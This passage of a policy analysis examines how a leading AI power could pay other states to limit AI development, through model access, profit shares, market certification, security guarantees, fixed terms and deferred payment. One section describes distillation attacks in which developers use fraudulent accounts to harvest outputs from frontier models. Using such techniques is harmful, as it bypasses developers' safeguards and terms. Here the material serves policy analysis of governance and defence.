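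The models with the strongest cyber capabilities are the hardest to get. In the episode Accascina describes, the Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's most capable model only for American institutions. Some foreign officials see advanced models early, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. But testing a model is different from having a right to use it, and Britain has not renounced AI development in return. No public agreement appears to offer foreign governments lasting use of such models in exchange for restraint.

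So far, American officials have mainly used chips and models to win customers and keep buyers away from Chinese technology. They have not tried trading access for lasting restraint, so their record can't show whether such a trade would work. It does show how often the terms of access can change within two years.

### When users copy the model

A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. It is a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. But because of distillation, a leader that gives followers access to its newest model in exchange for restraint may help others catch up with that model sooner.

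American companies reported large-scale copying of their models in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more in about six weeks, according to 台灣產經新聞網.

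CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That is at least 23 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used in one training stage of its R1 model. CNAS recounts that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named six Chinese developers and concluded that copying had significantly shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

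If one follower copied the leader's models and published the result, every follower would gain less from access. Suppose twenty followers each gain 33 a year from a four-month lead. If the copying brings free equivalents forward by a month, each follower's gain drops to 25, and the twenty together lose about 167 a year. The follower that copied bears only a twentieth of that loss and may gain a stronger AI industry. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can freely copy it from that developer's model, so the leader can't contain the damage by cutting off the developer that copied first.

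No one knows how much copying shortens the lag. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied material, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on scientific and coding tests, perhaps because those skills are easier to copy, but perhaps also because Chinese developers chose to concentrate on them. The companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in them, and China rejects the claims, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

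The strongest reply to the objection is that the copying took place without any benefit-sharing agreement. If developers can already get what they need through commercial accounts, a treaty that gave a few ministries access might add little risk. A treaty could even help prevent copying, because the leader would know who each user was and could make a ban on copying part of the restraint. The leader could also watch for unusually heavy use, such as millions of reasoning problems submitted by a ministry that only needs to summarise court records.

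Copiers also need chips to use what they copy, so a follower that accepted limits on large training runs could do less with copied answers. But the leader's answers could still leak to a developer outside the agreement, who would not face those limits.

Punishment may deter some copying. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that copiers have so far faced almost no consequences, and proposes penalties ranging from export restrictions to full financial sanctions, with clear conditions for lifting them. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Tom's Hardware considers copying hard to stop entirely. A leader that offers access in exchange for restraint should therefore expect that access to shorten the lag somewhat, especially for the skills that most users want.

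### The models a leader would least like to share

Safety agreements exist because some AI systems are dangerous. The newest models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet found or learned to control, but they are also the only models worth much as payment.

Testing each model before sharing it would reduce the danger but use up some or all of the follower's lead over free models. In the example of a four-month lag, two months of testing would cut the yearly benefit from 33 to about 17, and four months would eliminate it. Developers could instead test each model before releasing it to anyone. This would preserve the follower's lead but delay the leader's own customers too. That would work for ordinary commercial models, but a leader that feared a rival would be reluctant to wait.

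The leader could instead share the new model with safeguards, by running it on its own computers, refusing dangerous requests and keeping records of use. A hospital or a tax office would still get most of the model's value, but a follower that wanted the model for its army would lose much of it, and that follower also has the most to lose by holding back. Just Security also warns that copied models can keep much of the original's ability with weaker safeguards, and that a developer might then publish them.

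Narrower systems would reduce the problem further. A leader could share a model designed for drug discovery or for detecting disease outbreaks and hold back the general model it came from. Many such models would be useful for years. But rivals would have only a narrow capability to match, and the follower would want a new model whenever it had a new problem.

Cyber defence is perhaps the use of new models that best combines value to the follower with safety. The leader could let a follower's security team use a new model, under supervision, to search the follower's own power grid and hospitals for security flaws. The repairs would outlast the leader's advantage, and attackers everywhere would have fewer targets. But the leader would also learn about the flaws, and some of its officials might prefer to leave them open, so the follower would have to trust the leader with this knowledge.

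Sharing could also improve safety, because a follower with good access to a supervised system has less reason to build an unsupervised one. The CNAS advice on AI applications is based on this reasoning. The argument is persuasive for a state that mainly wants AI services, but much less so for one that wants to be sure nobody can take those services away.

### Depending on the supplier

If a follower stops building AI and relies on the leader's models, its engineers may move to other countries and its data centres may become outdated. The leader could then demand new concessions, and the follower would have little choice but to agree. Even a well-intentioned leader may change its terms for reasons unrelated to the follower.

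The American rule of November 2026 shows how this can happen to friendly countries. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centre operators could have invested on that basis. The new rule restricted that service and required licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on publication, on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

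According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop restricted companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. It also affected buyers in Brazil and Thailand, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. A follower that had given up its own AI programme would have been in the same position, with more to lose.

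Some dependence is necessary, because the leader's power to stop deliveries also makes the follower's promise believable. O'Keefe's proposal to expel members that break the rules relies on this power.

Competition gives the follower some protection against being cut off. A supplier that cuts off customers loses revenue and encourages others to buy elsewhere, and Chinese developers already publish strong open-weight models. But the payment's whole value lies in the newest models and chips. Only one or two other countries may be able to supply those, and they may want similar concessions.

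The agreement could instead limit when the leader may stop deliveries. The leader could agree to continue them until an independent body ruled on whether the follower had broken its promise. The leader would worry about supplying a cheating follower during an investigation that lasted months. The follower would still fear that a leader willing to break the agreement would also ignore the ruling.

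A reserve of chips would protect the follower even if the leader broke its word. In the earlier example, a reserve of 40,000 chips would replace two years of missed deliveries, giving the follower time to find another supplier or rebuild its own programme. But the reserve would also give a follower that secretly planned to build a forbidden system two years of full computing capacity after deliveries stopped.

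The two governments could store the reserve in a third country and let it release the chips only if the leader stopped deliveries without proof of a violation. An honest follower would then have its two years, while one that had cheated would get nothing. The third country would have to resist pressure from the leader, which few countries could do if they depend on the same supplier for their own chips.

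## Paying in other goods, and changing the terms of the restraint

A follower that accepts new models or chips in exchange for restraint depends on the few countries that can make them. Money is easier to replace and doesn't become outdated. If the leader pays out of AI profits, the payments may grow as the technology improves.

### A share of the profits

Dennis and colleagues describe a pledge of future profits, the Windfall Clause, that would take effect only if an AI company's profits passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies can sign most easily while such profits are still hypothetical, and a legally binding pledge would hold if they became real. An AI growth bond would instead pay followers dividends from publicly owned shares in AI companies. The shares should be worth more the more AI transforms the economy, so the bond would also insure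 recipients against some of the disruption.

At a 5% discount rate, a dividend that grows by 3% a year can justify a permanent promise if it starts at only 0.4 times the yearly cost of restraint. A benefit that falls fivefold a year would have to start at 33 times that cost. But the growing dividend would take about thirty years to match the yearly cost, and until then the follower would lose more each year than it received and would be relying on future payments to make up the difference.

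AI's success does not guarantee profits, either. If competition keeps lowering the price of a capability, most of the gain may go to users, and companies may never reach the threshold. A fund that also owned chipmakers and data centres would be less exposed to this risk. The follower would also be a user, so it would gain something from AI even if the fund returned little.

The leader may not keep paying. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this structure to attract investors, and it completed the change that October. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public benefit against profit but does not oblige it to redistribute anything. Governments also answer to domestic voters. A leader that has pulled far ahead has less to fear from stopping, and this is how cash payments break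 down in Stafford and Trager's model.

The leader could give the follower the shares outright, but the follower would then keep them even if it broke its promise. A trustee could instead hold the shares and pass on each year's dividend once inspectors had confirmed the restraint. This would make it harder for the leader to quietly stop paying, but the companies would still be subject to the leader's laws. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and any government that accepts foreign shares as payment will know that those could be frozen too.

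Money is fairly safe for the leader to give because it transfers no technology. A follower could spend the money on a forbidden system, but only if someone would sell it the chips.

### Access to markets

A payment can also keep its value because outsiders cannot get it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

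Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. National regulators enforce the standards. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that fail to meet key standards.

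This benefit could become more valuable as AI improves. Suppose a follower earns 10 a year from exports to certified countries, and a fifth of those exports use AI it developed itself. Losing those sales would cost it 2 a year, less than the 5 it loses through restraint. Once four fifths of its exports use its own AI, exclusion would cost it 8. But if it could sell half of the barred goods elsewhere, it would lose only 4, and the threat of exclusion wouldn't be enough to make it accept restraint.

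Trade sanctions often weaken because each country wants the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing from an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then have to act together to stop enforcing the rules, rather than to start, as is normally the case.

The proposal concerns safety standards for civilian AI and does not ask countries to give up developing it. Its import ban would do little to enforce a promise not to build, because a follower could use a certified foreign model in its factories and keep its own forbidden system for the army. Refusing to sell the follower chips would hurt it more. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the ban, because they cannot tell from a finished chair whether its designer used an uncertified model. They would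 have to rely on records kept at each stage of production, like those the timber trade uses to show that wood came from well-managed forests.

Certificates for individual AI systems face a related difficulty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified systems gain easier access to foreign markets, but that the networks through which countries recognise each other's certificates do not yet cover AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) concedes that certification may change little if buyers do not care about it, and finds that its effect in other sectors has depended on market and policy conditions. The value of a certificate to a follower is the sales the follower would lose without it.

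### A cartel of states and companies

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a smaller club in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that any limit on AI is hard to verify because military and civilian systems look almost identical, so inspectors would need to see code and data that states consider secret. They suggest making military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to carry a verifiable digital mark or run on distinct hardware.

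The leading states and companies would set these standards together and impose tighter restrictions on everyone else. Countries that wanted the members' military AI technology or security guarantees would have to adopt the standards too. Members would keep developing AI, so the newest technology would stay valuable and the cartel would decide who could have it.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe point out that certified timber sells at a higher price, and that the American chemical industry backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also provide enforcement that companies could not afford, as customs agencies do for the trade in certified diamonds. Governments are large buyers of AI and can set the terms on which they buy.

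Researchers disagree about whether the cartel could keep outsiders out. Vaynman and Volpe argue that no single country could control AI, because its development is widely spread and lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, say that AI's supply chain has several choke points, which make it easier to govern. The two groups may be describing different parts of the industry. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, while many can copy a method or publish a model. A cartel would therefore have much more to offer in hardware than in older models.

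Each member would also be tempted to sell to the customers the others had refused. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the arrangement works only if a member that cheats cannot keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it. That condition may hold for a slightly better targeting system. It fails if the first state to build much more general AI could disarm its rivals, which is when a leader would most want restraint. The follower would be joining a system designed to keep it in the lower tier.

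### Protection instead of technology

A state that wants advanced AI for its army may be hard to satisfy with money or trade. In an earlier example, such a state lost 10 a year through restraint, because it valued a forbidden system at 12 and could build and run it for 2. If the leader offered an alliance that met three quarters of the state's military need, the system would be worth only 3 and the state would lose only 1 a year through restraint. Falling AI prices would not undo that reduction.

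The follower has to believe that the leader would come to its defence. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The 1994 document did not oblige the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine, and neither did. During the Cold War, the United States made its promise to defend West Germany more believable by stationing troops there, since an invasion would have killed Americans from the first day. A leader might make its promise more believable in a similar way by running some of its essential computing in the follower's data centres, though a government can move computing work out of danger more easily than it can move an army.

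AI also makes it less clear what a guarantee covers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that cyberattacks and sabotage can be hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Shared defences avoid part of this problem because they protect the follower whoever the attacker is. Mueller adds that rewards have credibility problems too, and tend to work best when they are continuous and conditional on good behaviour. Help with defence fits that description better than a promise to go to war in the future.

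A follower may worry more about the leader than about any third country, so the leader could promise not to use its AI against followers that kept their side of the deal. The nuclear powers made similar pledges in 1995, shortly before the conference that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. They promised not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none, though most of the pledges had exceptions.

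Limits on what the leader may build would reassure a follower more, but there is much less precedent for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Inspection is part of the problem, because cyber weapons, unlike artillery shells, depend on secrecy and lose much of their value once an inspector has listed them.

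They also revive an idea from the early nuclear era, an international monopoly in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. A follower with a share in that organisation would own part of whatever AI was newest, so its benefit would not depreciate. The monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a worldwide system of limits, but its members might lose some sovereignty. The leader would also have to give up the lead it was trying to protect, which the United States was reluctant to do in 1946.

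### Limits with an end date

The two sides could agree to less restraint instead of improving the payment. A follower that promises to hold back for three years needs far less compensation than one that promises to do so forever. The table shows how large the initial benefit must be for a follower to accept terms of different lengths, as a multiple of the yearly cost of restraint, using the same 5% discount rate as before.

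| Length of the restraint | Benefit halves each year | Benefit falls fivefold each year | Benefit falls 50-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 10 years | 5.9 | 13 | 31 |
| For ever | 15 | 33 | 79 |

These multiples are high enough to get the follower to sign, but not to keep it in the agreement for the full term. A follower that accepts a three-year term for a benefit that starts at 4.7 times what it gives up, and falls fivefold a year, would prefer to leave after about one year. The term therefore has to be short, or leaving early has to carry a penalty. The leader would also have to offer something new at each renewal.

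Renewal lets both sides correct a bad guess about how AI would develop, which was the attraction of a fixed term in Koremenos's account of the nuclear treaty. But the follower can build more cheaply at each renewal, so it can ask for more. A leader that expects this may try to secure a long term at the start, when the follower is weakest.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers gave its limits different end dates. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, it could enrich with only about 5,000 basic centrifuges. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. Iran's promise not to build a bomb had no end date. In exchange, the other parties lifted sanctions related to its nuclear programme.

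Critics objected that the agreement only postponed the problem, because Iran could wait, collect the benefits and then legally build a much larger enrichment industry. President Obama conceded part of this in April 2015, saying that by years 13 to 15 the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb might have shrunk almost to zero. Defenders replied that a delay of more than a decade was valuable, and that a future president would have the same options as Obama and know much more about Iran's programme.

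The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, before any of the main nuclear limits had expired, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. The case therefore provides little evidence about expiry, but it is another example of a stronger party that stopped delivering what it had promised.

The objection is more serious for AI. In the earlier example of falling building costs, a forbidden system that cost 200 at the start of a three-year term would cost about 7 at the end. If all the limits ended on the same day, the follower's power would jump, and in Powell's model a large enough jump gives the leader a reason to act beforehand. Staggered end dates would make the change more gradual. An AI agreement might cap large training runs for 18 months at a time but require states to report large clusters of chips for ten years. Reporting is only a small burden on the follower,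 so a small benefit can sustain it for longer.

One rule in the Iran agreement could protect a follower. Any party that believed Iran had seriously broken the agreement could start a 30-day process, after which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the process in 2025. An AI agreement could apply the same rule in the other direction, so that the restraint lapsed on a set date unless the follower voted to renew it. The leader would then have to keep the offer attractive enough to renew, and the follower could end the restraint without having to withdraw.

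### Paying later

Access to a fixed capability delivers most of its value early, but economic theory suggests that most of the payment for keeping a promise should usually come late.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies two parties who make a new agreement in every period. One party pays and must honour the current agreement, but it can walk away before the next. The other can take the pay and then break its word. Ray looks at sequences of agreements that both sides would keep and that could not be improved for one without hurting the other. If the temptation to cheat limits what the parties can agree to, every such sequence settles, after a limited number of periods, into the arrangement best for the party that could cheat.

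A worker who has already received this month's wage can keep it and do nothing, but the promise of a high wage next year discourages shirking in every month until then. The employer can therefore get more work today by deferring some pay, and both sides can share the gain. In one of Ray's examples, working hours rise gradually while the employer takes most of the gains, and the worker's pay jumps at the end.

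In a simple example that ignores discounting, a follower loses 5 a year through restraint for five years, and the leader will give it compensation worth 30 in total. At the start of the fourth year, the follower unexpectedly gets a chance to gain 12 by breaking the agreement.

- If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower has nothing left to lose and breaks the agreement.
- If the leader pays 6 a year, the follower gives up 12 in payments by leaving but saves 10 in restraint. It is only 2 worse off before counting the gain of 12, so it leaves.
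- If the leader pays all 30 at the end, leaving would cost the follower 30 and save it 10. That loss of 20 is more than the gain, so it stays.

But in the last case the leader ends the fifth year owing 30, with nothing more to gain from the follower, so it may well refuse to pay. Ray avoids this problem by assuming that the current agreement binds the payer and that the payer never has to accept a future in which it loses overall, but no court holds a state to even one year of an agreement.

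Ray also considers whether a payer would simply replace the other party once the expensive years arrived. If replacement cost nothing, the payer would do it, and late payment would be impossible. The payer might keep the agreement if finding a replacement was expensive or if others would punish it for breaking its word. Both deterrents look reasonably strong here, because paying Brazil to hold back is no substitute for paying Indonesia, and every other follower would be watching. However, a leader about to sign its last agreement would have less to fear from a bad reputation.

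The leader could also deposit each year's payment with a third party before the year began, which would come closer to Ray's assumption. A fund could set aside more shares for the follower with each year of verified restraint and hand them over after ten years. Impatient governments would still resist, because a payment ten years away is worth 61% of its face value at a 5% discount rate but only 16% at 20%. The ministers who sign the agreement will also probably have left office before the payment arrives.

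The other difficulty is that the worker in Ray's model always has the same outside options, while a follower's improve as building models gets cheaper. Payments to the follower would therefore have to rise faster than in Ray's model. Access to models could still be useful as an early instalment, because it is worth most in the first year, when a fund has paid out nothing.

### The same terms as later signatories

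A government asked to sign first may suspect that others will get a better deal by waiting. The leader can address this with an equal-terms clause, promising early signatories any better terms it later gives someone else.

The 2009 civil nuclear agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, in which the Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, has such a clause. The United States agreed to give the Emirates terms no less favourable than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it has no automatic right to the same terms.

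The clause also covers only American cooperation agreements, so it did not apply to the 2015 Iran agreement. That agreement accepted limited enrichment by a country that the Emirates regarded as a threat, and this was the comparison the Emirates cared about. According to Ed Royce, then chair of the US House of Representatives' foreign affairs committee, the Emirati ambassador told him that his country no longer felt bound to forgo enrichment.

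A clause guaranteeing equal terms also makes a leader bargain harder. If ten followers have each accepted 10 a year and an eleventh asks for 15, agreeing costs the leader 15 a year without the clause and 65 with it, because the other ten get 5 more each. The leader will probably refuse. Followers then have less reason to hold out for a better offer, but a state that really needs more than 10 may never join.

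An equal share of a model still loses value as the model ages. The clause is more useful if the leader keeps making agreements, because a follower that signed in 2027 would then be entitled to whatever model the leader offered a new member in 2030. It would become worthless once the leader had nobody left to recruit.

### Accepting that restraint is temporary

Some advocates would give up on a lasting promise. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that trying to stop proliferation is the wrong response to the misuse of AI, because capabilities get cheaper too quickly. She would instead prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. In RAND's counterproliferation framework, controls are likewise a way to gain limited time to build defences.

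In such a bargain, the follower would hold back while both sides repaired vulnerable software, screened orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiled protective equipment. The restraint would end when the defences were ready or the capability had become common anyway. In exchange, the leader could help the follower with those defences. Unlike an old model, a working disease-surveillance system keeps its value when AI gets cheaper. The leader would also have its own reason to keep helping, since an epidemic that started in the follower's territory could spread to the leader's.

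The defences may not be ready in time. If free models match a new capability after four months and the defences take two years, the work has to begin 20 months before the capability appears. An agreement that delayed free release by a year would reduce this head start to eight months. Either way, governments would need to know which capability was coming and spend money on a danger that nobody had yet seen.

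Adaptation also works only if an adequate defence exists. That seems plausible for many software flaws, since the same AI can find and repair them, but less certain for engineered pathogens. Adaptation offers little protection against the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, an AI system that nobody can control, because no one can say how long the buffer would have to be. A leader that wants to stay ahead of a rival army would also get only a delay, since temporary restraint means accepting that the follower will eventually have the capability.

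These remedies can be combined. The table shows whether each one's value lasts, whether the leader would keep providing what it promised, and whether the remedy adds to the danger.

| Remedy | Does the value last? | Will the leader keep paying? | Does it raise risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit shares, equity or a global fund | Yes, and it may grow, if AI companies stay profitable | Doubtful; a trustee helps | Slightly, since money can buy chips |
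| Market access under certification | Yes, while members have the markets that matter | Likely, if certification requires enforcement | Low, though rival trading blocs could form |
| Cartel of states and companies | Yes for chips and new systems; no for older models | Only while members resist selling to outsiders | It could spread military AI among members |
| Security guarantees and shared defences | Yes, while the threat lasts | Uncertain for guarantees; more likely for defences | Guarantees could draw the leader into a war |
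| Limits on the leader | Yes, while the leader observes them | More likely for limits on use than on development | Low, unless the leader cheats secretly |
| Fixed terms with review | It only has to last one term | The leader must make a new offer at each renewal | Yes, when limits expire |
| Later payment | Yes, if the payment is in money or shares | Least likely, unless a third party holds the payment | Low until payment is due; a default could end the restraint |
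| Equal-terms clause | Only if the leader keeps making better offers | It makes the leader less willing to improve them | Low, but some states may stay out |
| Temporary restraint with defences | The defences last; the restraint does not | Likely, where the defences also protect the leader | Yes, if the defences are late or do not work |
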